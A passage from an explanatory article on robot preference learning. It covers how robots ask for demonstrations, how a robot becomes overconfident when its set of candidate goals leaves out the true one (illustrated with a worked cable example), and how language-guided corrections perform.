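A fixed threshold for asking, like the one Chung's team gave their robot, doesn't take into account how disruptive the interruption would be or the chance that the help won't work.

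Robots can also ask for another demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares several ways for a real robot arm to ask: without giving any context, after acting out what it has learned so far, or while explaining which features of the task it needs help with. The researchers expect explanations to produce the most useful demonstrations. This is plausible because a person who only watches the robot fail has to work out what it misunderstood.

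### When the true goal is missing

More evidence can make a robot more confident in the wrong goal if its list of possible goals leaves out the true one. Suppose a woman keeps moving a robot's arm away from a loose cable, but the robot considers only two goals, avoiding the laptop and staying near the table. Each correction has a probability of 0.02 under the first goal and 0.01 under the second. After ten independent corrections, the robot favours avoiding the laptop by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, although neither goal explains her behaviour well.

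The robot could detect this by checking how well its best explanation fits. If random pushes on the arm would produce each correction with probability 0.05, both goals explain the corrections worse than chance does. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Andreea Bobu's group that gives a correction less weight when the robot's current hypotheses explain it badly. This keeps the robot from becoming too confident, but doesn't give it any information about the cable.

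A question with fixed answers has the same weakness. If the robot asks "Laptop or table?", she may choose the laptop because it is closer to the cable. An open question lets her name the cable, as long as the robot can recognise it and add it to the list.

Adding possibilities can also make a robot perform worse. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people used words to correct a simulated robot arm through a series of changing preferences. The researchers' own system kept performing well after it had learned what a person wanted, while the systems they compared it with got worse as they accumulated features unrelated to the person's preferences.
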